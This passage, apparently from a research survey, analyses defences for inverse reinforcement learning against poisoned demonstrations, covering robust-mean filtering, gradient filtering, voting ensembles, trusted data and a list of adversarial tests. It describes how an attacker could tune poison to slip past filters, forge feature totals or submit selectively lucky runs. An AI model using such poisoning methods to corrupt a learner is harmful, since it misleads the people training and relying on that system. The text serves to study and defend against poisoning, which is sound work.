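Divide and Repair can't be used directly for IRL because it requires a known reward. Its classifier learns from examples labeled by their returns, and its rule for overriding a rejection also compares returns. An owner could ask people to rate the recordings instead, but the method would still need clean examples of every good way to do the task, or it might reject honest demonstrations that take a different approach. The Waterloo study of trajectory embeddings needed neither labels nor rewards, but it didn't produce a working detector.

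### Robustness to other problems

Some papers use "robust" for problems unrelated to dishonest demonstrators. Of these, *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, by Viano, Huang and colleagues (including Kamalaruban and Cevher from the 2019 paper), is the closest to the teaching theorem. It covers the case where the expert's environment and the MCE-IRL learner's respond differently to the same actions, as two cars with different brakes would.

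Suppose one action leads to a good state and another to a bad state. Both actions always work in the learner's environment, but in the expert's environment the good action leads to the bad state 10% of the time. The learner therefore sees the bad state in 10% of the recordings. Because the good action never fails in its own environment, the learner can match that rate only by choosing the bad action 10% of the time.

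Viano and colleagues' algorithm adds an imaginary opponent that takes control with probability 1 − α at each step and makes the worst possible move. The learner chooses the reward so that the player and opponent together visit states as often as the expert did. It then deploys the player without the opponent. With α = 0.9, the opponent accounts for the failures in this example, so the player always chooses the good action.

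The same calculation applies to poisoning because the algorithm uses only how often each state occurs. It can't distinguish recordings of an expert whose good action fails 10% of the time from a dataset in which an attacker supplied 10% of the recordings and always chose the bad action. In this simple task, the algorithm would therefore remove the effect of the poison completely.

This protection, however, requires the attacker to behave like the modeled opponent. The opponent always takes the action that is worst under the learned reward, so an attacker who promotes a mediocre action doesn't fit the model. The match also fails on longer tasks. An opponent who intervenes in 10% of steps leaves only 35% of ten-step runs untouched, while an attacker with 10% of the recordings leaves 90% untouched. The owner also has to choose α. In the 60–40 example with 20% poisoned and α = 0.8, a player who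 chooses safe 60% of the time fits the data just as well as one who chooses risky 65% of the time.

Viano and colleagues tested their robust version of MCE-IRL on grid worlds in which up to 20% of the expert's moves were random. Ordinary MCE-IRL got worse as the mismatch between the expert's and learner's environments grew, while the robust version stayed close to a policy trained on the true reward. The robust version did slightly worse than ordinary MCE-IRL in some cases with little expert noise. The main plots use the best value of α for each learner environment, which a user wouldn't know in advance. Viano and colleagues didn't test poisoned demonstrations.

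Training for perturbed observations helps even less. It aims to keep a policy's behaviour steady when its observations contain small errors at run time, such as noise in a camera image. A policy that has learned from poisoned demonstrations to drive close to pedestrians will still do so when the images contain such errors. The training might weaken a backdoor if it happens to add marks like the attacker's to images paired with many different actions, because the mark would then no longer predict one action.

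Recent work on poisoned rewards doesn't address corrupted demonstrations either. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) trains agents to cope with corrupted rewards while they learn from recent experience. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues approximated more realistic environments as linear MDPs and found that their test for intrinsically robust tasks also predicted which attacks would succeed in those environments. An IRL learner receives no rewards that an attacker could alter, and neither method checks whether demonstrations are genuine.

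### Attackers who know the defence

None of the experiments on these defences used demonstrations designed to evade them. Hussein and colleagues reversed actions or removed ingredients, Liu and colleagues used random values, and Kim and colleagues studied demonstrators who were limited but not malicious. Dasgupta's gradient attack comes closest because it uses the learner's reward function, but it isn't designed to fool the classifier. Dasgupta expects that clever adversaries would learn to do so and suggests modelling the contest as a game in future work.

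Such an attacker wouldn't need much computing power. It could attack entropy weighting by copying honest demonstrators except where they disagree with one another. It could attack the strict version of feasible reward sets by submitting one demonstration that it claims is perfect. Dasgupta notes that an adversary could attack Divide and Repair by staying close to the clean trajectories and making a few wrong moves at critical states, which is why the method uses two measures of distance instead of one. Whether two are enough is still untested.

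## What would a robust method require?

Some attacks defeat every defence, because the same dataset could have come from different honest demonstrators and a different attacker. A robust method can at best keep the damage from such attacks close to the unavoidable minimum, and it must do so without discarding too much honest data.

### What the data can't reveal

An attacker who supplies a share δ of the demonstrations can make two honest populations look identical if the total variation distance between them is at most δ/(1 − δ) (*Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, 2015). For a 10% share, this limit is 11.1 percentage points.

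In the two-action example, suppose honest demonstrators choose the safe action 60% of the time and an attacker with a 10% share always shows the risky one. The safe action then makes up 54% of the dataset. It also makes up 54% if honest demonstrators choose the safe action 48.9% of the time and the attacker always shows the safe action. The owner sees the same data either way, although honest demonstrators prefer the safe action in the first case and the risky action in the second.

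More generally, if a fraction q of the whole dataset is safe and a fraction δ is poisoned, the safe fraction among honest demonstrations can be anywhere from (q − δ)/(1 − δ) to q/(1 − δ). The owner can be sure that honest demonstrators prefer the safe action only if q is above (1 + δ)/2. An attacker who always shows the risky action can remove this certainty with a smaller poisoned share than is needed to reverse the greedy choice. If honest demonstrators choose the safe action 99% of the time, the owner loses certainty at a poisoned share of 32.9%, while the greedy choice reverses at 49.5%. If they choose it 60% of the time, the thresholds are 9.1% and 16.7%.

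A better algorithm can hardly help when the task has only one choice. If 54% of the demonstrations are safe and δ is 10%, the honest demonstrators' rate of safe choices lies between 48.9% and 60%. The best guess is the midpoint, which is wrong by at most 5.6 percentage points, while the ordinary average is wrong by at most 6. Any larger improvement requires either an assumption about honest demonstrators or data that the attacker can't influence.

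At δ = 1/2 the limit is 100%, so the attacker can make any two populations look the same. A dataset with 500 safe recordings and 500 risky ones may come from honest people who always choose the safe option and an attacker who always chooses the risky one, or the other way round.

More data does not remove the problem either. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024), the best achievable worst-case error is the larger of the ordinary sampling error and a term that depends on the poisoned share and the type of distribution. If 1% of demonstrations are poisoned and the demonstrator prefers one option 60% of the time, that term is about half a percentage point. Sampling error falls below this after roughly 10,000 demonstrations, and more data then helps little unless it also reduces the poisoned share.

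### A robust average for MCE-IRL

With a linear reward, MCE-IRL uses only the average features of the demonstrations, so a natural design is to estimate this average with a method that resists outliers and then fit the reward as usual. This combination is a proposal based on results that statisticians developed for other purposes.

The median is the best-known robust average, but it estimates the wrong quantity here. If most drives pass no pedestrians, the median number of pedestrians is zero, however the other drivers behave. If 60% of demonstrations are safe, the median of the "safe" feature is 1, and the learner would infer that everyone always chooses the safe action. Even for symmetric data, taking the median of each feature separately can produce an error that grows with the square root of the number of features.

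Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, describe an alternative called filtering. Their attacker may inspect all the honest samples, remove a share δ of them and put anything in their place. Applied to demonstrations, one version of the filter works as follows:

1. Compute each demonstration's feature totals from its recorded states and actions.
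2. Find the direction in feature space along which these totals vary most.
3. If the variance in that direction is no larger than honest demonstrators could plausibly produce, stop and return the average.
4. Otherwise, score each demonstration by its squared distance from the average along that direction. Keep the scores of the most distant share δ and set the rest to zero.
5. Remove each demonstration with a probability equal to its score divided by the highest score, then go back to step 2.

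The filter works because poison can't move the average far without increasing the variance. To shift the average by Δ, a share δ of the demonstrations must lie about Δ/δ away from the honest average in the same direction, which adds about Δ²/δ to the variance in that direction. Poisoned demonstrations scattered in random directions largely cancel out, so the filter doesn't need to find every one. It also removes some honest demonstrations, but the scores ensure that, on average, it removes at least as many poisoned ones.

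Let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of honest feature totals in every direction. With d features and, ignoring logarithms, at least on the order of d/δ demonstrations, Diakonikolas and Kane prove that the error is at most a constant times

σ√δ

The randomised filter achieves this with probability at least two thirds. The number of features doesn't appear in the bound. No method can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor, because a share δ of honest demonstrations could lie σ/√δ from the rest without pushing the variance above σ². An attacker who replaces those demonstrations removes their contribution to the average, δ · σ/√δ = σ√δ.

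When the attacker's average features lie a distance r from the honest average, the ordinary average has an error of δ·r, so filtering has the better guarantee only when r is larger than roughly σ/√δ. The table gives exact figures for a filter that stops once the variance is at most 2σ². The figures are for the case where honest demonstrations have variance σ² in the attacked direction and all poisoned demonstrations have the same features.

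| Poisoned share | Greatest distance the filter ignores | Shift caused at that distance | Shift of the ordinary average at distance 10σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.1σ | 0.10σ | 0.10σ |
| 5% | 4.7σ | 0.24σ | 0.50σ |
| 10% | 3.5σ | 0.35σ | 1.00σ |
| 20% | 2.7σ | 0.55σ | 2.00σ |

When 1% of the demonstrations are poisoned, filtering doesn't help, because even poison ten standard deviations away passes the filter. At 20%, the same poison would shift the ordinary average by two standard deviations, and the filter would detect it.

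Filtering also matters more when there are many features. A simpler defence rejects any demonstration that lies too far from the centre of the data. If the features are independent and Gaussian, a cut-off that keeps 99% of honest demonstrations is about 4.5σ from the centre with eight features and about 30σ with 800. If 10% of the demonstrations are poisoned and lie just inside the cut-off, they can shift the average by about 0.45σ with eight features and 3σ with 800. For the eight-feature driving learner, the simpler defence would be nearly as good as the filter.

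In the two-action example, how well the filter works depends heavily on σ. With 900 honest demonstrations, 99% of them safe, and 100 poisoned ones that are all risky, the variance is 0.0099 among the honest demonstrations and 0.097 in the mixture. The filter removes 100 of the 109 risky demonstrations, so the remaining data are again 99% safe. This is consistent with the impossibility result because the owner, by setting σ² to 0.0099, has supplied the extra information that honest demonstrators nearly always agree. If only 60% of honest demonstrations were safe, σ² would be 0.24. A feature that is always 0 or 1 can't have a variance above 0.25, so the filter would never remove anything, though it also wouldn't make the attack worse, as entropy weighting can.

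The owner has to choose σ and δ. An upper limit on δ is enough, as *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (2020) points out for a related method. For σ, Diakonikolas and Kane note that poison can greatly increase the measured variance but can't reduce it by much. Doubling the measured variance of a large dataset therefore gives a safe upper limit, but if poison has inflated that variance, the higher limit also lets more poison through.

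### Obvious poison and quiet poison

An attacker who knows about the filter does best by placing demonstrations just close enough to the honest ones to pass it, so the filter limits the damage but doesn't prevent it.

The filter helps much more when honest demonstrators behave consistently, and the Waterloo results give a rough idea of how much. In CliffWorld, a 10% share of adversarial demonstrations caused a loss of about 1.6 points per unit of distance, and 9.6 points in the loosest attack. If honest routes varied by σ = 1, the attacker's best distance against the filter would be 3.5 and the loss would be 5.6 points. If they varied by only σ = 0.3, the loss would fall to about 1.7 points.

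These figures apply only to a policy that matches the average features, not to a greedy one trained on the learned reward. Filtering also does not guarantee accurate weights. In the two-action example with 99% safe demonstrations, σ√δ is 0.031 at a 10% share. Dividing by the curvature of 0.0099 shows that the estimate of λ could be off by about 3, when the correct value is 4.6.

### When no policy can match the average

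Filtering can create an average that no policy could produce. Suppose honest demonstrators take a shortcut in 2% of their runs, and half of those runs end in a bad state. The filter may remove the failed runs as outliers, because the bad state is rare and far from everything else. In the remaining data, the shortcut always succeeds. An attacker can create the same impossible average by submitting only lucky runs, and it again pushes the weights to their cap.

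The solution is to match the robust average μ̂ only approximately. The learner looks for the policy with the highest causal entropy among those with

‖ μ(π) − μ̂ ‖ ≤ κ

where the tolerance κ is at least as large as the estimator's error. The true honest average is then always within reach, provided honest demonstrators followed some policy in this environment. In terms of the reward weights, the tolerance adds a penalty to the objective that MCE-IRL minimises:

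g(λ) + κ‖λ‖

This combination is also a proposal, but its guarantee has a short proof. The learned policy's features are within κ of the robust average, which is within κ of the honest average, so the loss in true reward is at most 2κ‖w‖, where w is the true weight vector.

The tolerance makes the policy more random, even on clean data. With 99% safe demonstrations and κ = 0.03, the learner chooses the safe action 96% of the time and λ falls from 4.6 to 3.2. With 54% safe demonstrations and κ = 0.06, choosing each action half the time is within the tolerance, so the learner sets λ to zero. This is reasonable because the data can't show which action honest people prefer. The owner could then ask someone directly. Gleave and Toyer mention that comparison questions can resolve ambiguities that demonstrations leave, though they demand more mental effort from the user.

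Approximate matching also limits the damage from a poisoned demonstration in a situation that no honest one covers, such as the road with the unusual sign. At the minimum of the penalised objective, the remaining gap in each feature is κ times that feature's share of the weight vector:

μ̂ − μ(π) = κ · λ/‖λ‖

If one recording in a thousand shows the risky action at the sign, the gap for that feature can't exceed 0.001. With κ = 0.03 and a weight vector of length 10, the weight on the sign is at most 0.33. If nothing else distinguishes the two actions there, the soft policy takes the risky one at most 58% of the time.

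The same rule limits the effect of honest evidence about rare situations. If ten honest drives in a thousand show how to behave near a pedestrian, they can support a weight of at most 3.3, even if the drivers' true weight is much higher. The squared penalty discussed earlier also keeps weights small, but its gap grows with the weights, while this penalty keeps the total gap within κ.

### Rewards from neural networks

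A neural-network reward has no fixed list of features to average, but the learner still adjusts the reward's parameters by averaging over demonstrations. Each demonstration contributes a gradient that compares the recorded behaviour with the current policy's, and an attacker influences training through these gradients.

Diakonikolas and Kane describe two ways to protect this kind of training. The first replaces the ordinary average of the examples' gradients with a robust average at every training step. The second trains normally until the average gradient is close to zero, filters the individual gradients, and trains again if the filter removed anything. The second is much faster in practice because it runs the filter less often. Using either method with IRL is also a proposal.

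If the variance of the honest gradients stays bounded throughout training, these methods find parameters at which the true average gradient is at most on the order of √δ. This means the learner is near the best solution if the objective is convex, but for a neural network it shows only that small changes to the parameters no longer help much. Gleave and Toyer add that the feature-matching justification for MCE-IRL doesn't hold for non-linear rewards, although such rewards still seem to work well in practice. The proof that the loss is at most 2κ‖w‖ therefore doesn't apply to them.

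The filter also needs on the order of d/δ demonstrations, where d is now the number of parameters. For a small network with a million parameters and a 10% poisoned share, that is about ten million demonstrations. Filtering only the last layer's gradients would require far fewer, but the attacker could then hide the effect in the other layers.

Filtering gradients can also help when the reward is linear. The gradient that Kamalaruban and colleagues use compares the driver and the learner from the same starting state, which removes differences caused by the starting state rather than the driver. For example, even a careful driver passes many cars when starting on a crowded road. Suppose differences between roads contribute a variance of 1, and differences between drivers on the same road contribute 0.1. Once the learner behaves roughly like the honest drivers, the comparison cuts the variance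 from 1.1 to about 0.1. The largest shift the attacker can cause without being noticed then becomes 3.3 times smaller.

### Learners that update after every demonstration

A sequential learner that discards each demonstration after use can't filter its whole history, but its owner can use smaller steps to limit how far each demonstration moves the weights. However, the earlier comparison of step sizes showed that shrinking the steps too quickly gives early attackers a lasting influence.

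Clipping limits the length of each update. It seems like a more selective remedy because it affects only unusually large updates. In the two-action example with step size 1, a limit of 0.1 reduces the effect of a risky demonstration near λ = 4.6 from 0.99 to 0.1. Reversing the preference then takes 46 risky demonstrations in a row instead of six.

But clipping also changes what the method learns from honest data, because the largest updates come from the rarest behaviour. The table shows the estimates the learner converges to with a clipping limit of 0.1.

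| Demonstrations that are safe | Safe choices without clipping | Safe choices with clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 93% |
| 48% | 48% | 9% |

The last row shows a 60% preference after an attacker has supplied 20% of the data. Clipping turns a slight majority into a strong one, so it helps the attacker as soon as the majority changes. Reducing the step size to 0.1 gives similar protection against a sudden burst of risky demonstrations, since it takes about 56 of them to reverse the preference, and it leaves the long-run average correct. Clipping is more useful against forged features, which could otherwise let a single demonstration move the weights by any amount.

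Limiting each source's weight addresses a different weakness, since it keeps an attacker from gaining influence by submitting many demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer give the example of vehicle manufacturers learning from their customers' driving. Suppose 100 honest customers each upload five drives and one attacker uploads 500. If the manufacturer averages each customer's drives before averaging over all 101 customers, the poisoned share falls from 50% to about 1%. Filtering would also work better on customer averages than on individual drives, because averaging ten drives per customer, for example, cuts the variance due to chance to a tenth.

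A household robot could apply the same idea by limiting how much each person can change λ. If the limit is 0.5 per week, one visitor with six risky demonstrations can lower λ only from 4.6 to 4.1, which raises the soft policy's rate of risky choices from 1% to 1.6%. Reversing the preference within that week would take ten people. This limit is a proposal, and it works only if the attacker can't easily invent new identities. It also slows down a resident who has a good reason to correct the robot repeatedly.

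Robust averaging becomes harder when data arrive gradually. *Online Robust Mean Estimation* (2023) analyses a filter for samples that reveal their values piece by piece over T rounds. The filter's error bound has an extra factor of log T, and the paper shows that a proof using only the same two properties can't give a much better bound. An owner who can store old demonstrations and refit the reward regularly avoids this difficulty and most of the sensitivity to the order in which demonstrations arrive.

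### Voting among separately trained learners

Filtering depends on assumptions about how honest demonstrators vary. Voting gives a guarantee without those assumptions, but it needs a lot of data. The paper on the lethal dose conjecture mentioned this kind of defence for classification, and *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) adapted it to offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories that include rewards.

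One method assigns each trajectory to one of u groups by a fixed calculation on the trajectory itself, so changing one trajectory can't move another to a different group. It trains a separate policy on each group. At run time, the policies vote and the agent takes the most popular action. Adding or removing K trajectories can change at most K votes, so the chosen action stays the same if its lead over the runner-up is larger than 2K. For example, if 36 of 50 policies vote to brake and 14 vote to accelerate, the lead is 22 and the agent still brakes after any 10 additions or removals. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes.

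Wu and colleagues also calculate a lower limit on total reward. Their program finds the actions an attacker allowed K changes could force in each state, follows every path that could result, and reports the lowest total reward. This calculation assumes a deterministic environment and a fixed starting state.

They tested the method with three learning algorithms on three simulated tasks (Freeway, Breakout and Highway). Using more groups generally gave stronger guarantees. Some states are much easier to attack than others because the vote is close, so two versions of the method also count votes from the previous few states. This helped on Freeway, where a good action usually stays good for several steps, but simple voting was often better on the other two tasks. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes another certified defence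 for the same setting.

The argument about votes doesn't depend on how each policy is learned. A further proposal is for the owner to run MCE-IRL on every group and let the resulting greedy policies vote. One advantage over a single robust reward is that if the owner recomputed each group's policy from its learned reward in a new environment, K changes to the data would still affect at most K votes.

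The drawback is that each learner sees only a small part of the data. The table shows how many added demonstrations a unanimous vote can withstand at most, with 1,000 demonstrations in total.

| Groups | Demonstrations per group | Additions tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 4 |
| 50 | 20 | 24 |
| 200 | 5 | 99 |

With more groups, unanimity becomes less likely. If honest demonstrators choose the safe action 60% of the time, about 38 of 50 groups will contain a safe majority, and the vote is guaranteed to withstand 12 added demonstrations. A single batch learner with the same 1,000 demonstrations keeps the safe action as its greedy choice until the attacker adds 200 risky ones. The voting guarantee is much smaller because it assumes that the attacker controls the vote of every group with a poisoned demonstration, although one addition rarely changes a group's vote.

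This kind of guarantee means only that poisoning won't change the action, and the action may have been wrong from the start. If 10 drives in 1,000 pass a pedestrian, at least 40 of the 50 groups contain no such drive. The policies trained on those groups may still choose the same action near pedestrians, and the guarantee will then cover that action even though their training data contained no evidence for it. Wu and colleagues warn users not to trust the guarantee when an attacker may be able to change many trajectories or the training algorithm.

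### Honest people who look like attackers

A defence that removes unusual demonstrations will sometimes remove honest ones. Suppose 10% of drivers give way to cyclists at unmarked crossings and none of the drivers is an attacker. If the owner expects demonstrators to agree 99% of the time and sets δ to 10%, the filter removes every driver who gives way, and the learner infers that no drivers do.

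No automatic rule can prevent this entirely, because an attacker could have produced the same recordings. Raising σ keeps the minority but also admits poisoned recordings that are equally unusual. The σ√δ guarantee does not protect the minority either, because it applies to the overall average, which may barely change when a behaviour disappears completely.

The owner can still avoid discarding some honest demonstrations. Comparing demonstrations only with others from similar situations stops the filter from treating night drives as suspicious just because most people drive by day. The owner can also inspect a group before deleting it. The filter identifies how the group differs, such as "gives way more often", which is easier for a person to judge than a list of anomalous recordings. If the owner can't tell whether a group is honest, learning a separate reward for each group is safer than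 silently averaging them or discarding the smaller one.

### What a small trusted set adds

A few demonstrations from people the owner knows can settle questions that no amount of anonymous data can. In the dataset with 500 safe and 500 risky recordings, one trusted demonstration is strong evidence of which action honest people prefer if they choose it 99% of the time. If they choose it only 60% of the time, the owner needs about 65 trusted demonstrations to identify it with 95% confidence.

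Trusted data can also replace the untrusted data. The average of m trusted demonstrations has a typical error of at most σ√(d/m). Up to constants, this matches the filter's error of σ√δ when m = d/δ. For eight features and a 10% poisoned share, m is 80. An owner who has 80 trusted demonstrations may gain little from adding thousands of untrusted ones, at least for estimating average features. With 800 features, the owner would need 8,000 trusted demonstrations, and the untrusted data become much more valuable.

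A smaller trusted set can still help set the filter. It gives an estimate of σ that the attacker can't inflate, and it can show whether a suspicious group includes behaviour that trusted people also display. But it has to cover the situations that matter. If all the trusted drivers drove in summer, the set doesn't help the owner tell whether slow driving on ice is honest. The owner also has to keep the set secure, since one poisoned recording in a set of 20 makes up 5% of it.

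### Tests for a claimed defence

None of the proposals above should count as a defence until someone has tried hard to break it. Random noise and reversed actions aren't sufficient tests, because a real attacker can adapt. The following tests would show whether a defence works and what it costs:

- **An attacker who knows the defence.** This attacker should know the thresholds and try a range of distances from the honest data. Against the filter, the most harmful poison at a 10% share sits about 3.5σ away, so a test at 10σ would make the filter look far better than it is.
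- **Clean data.** The results should include performance with no attacker, broken down by situation and type of demonstrator. An overall average can hide the loss of a rare but important behaviour.
- **Simple alternatives.** The comparison should include an ordinary average, a basic distance check and a learner that uses only the trusted data. In the Divide and Repair experiments, most of the recovery probably came from the trusted trajectories.
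- **Wrong settings.** The owner will rarely know δ or σ exactly. Tests should set each to half and twice its true value.
- **Share and number.** Experiments should vary the poisoned share and the number of poisoned demonstrations separately, and should include poison in situations that no honest demonstration covers.
- **The policy that people will use.** Researchers should measure true reward for the soft policy and for a policy trained to maximise the learned reward, both in the original environment and in one with different dynamics.
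- **The worst moment.** For a sequential learner, the lowest performance at any point in the stream matters as well as the final result, since the owner may deploy the policy just after an attack.
- **Forged recordings.** Testers should submit feature totals that don't match the recorded actions, transitions that can't happen, and selections of real runs in which a dangerous action happened to turn out well. Recomputing the features and checking the transitions will catch the first two, but every recording in the third attack is genuine.
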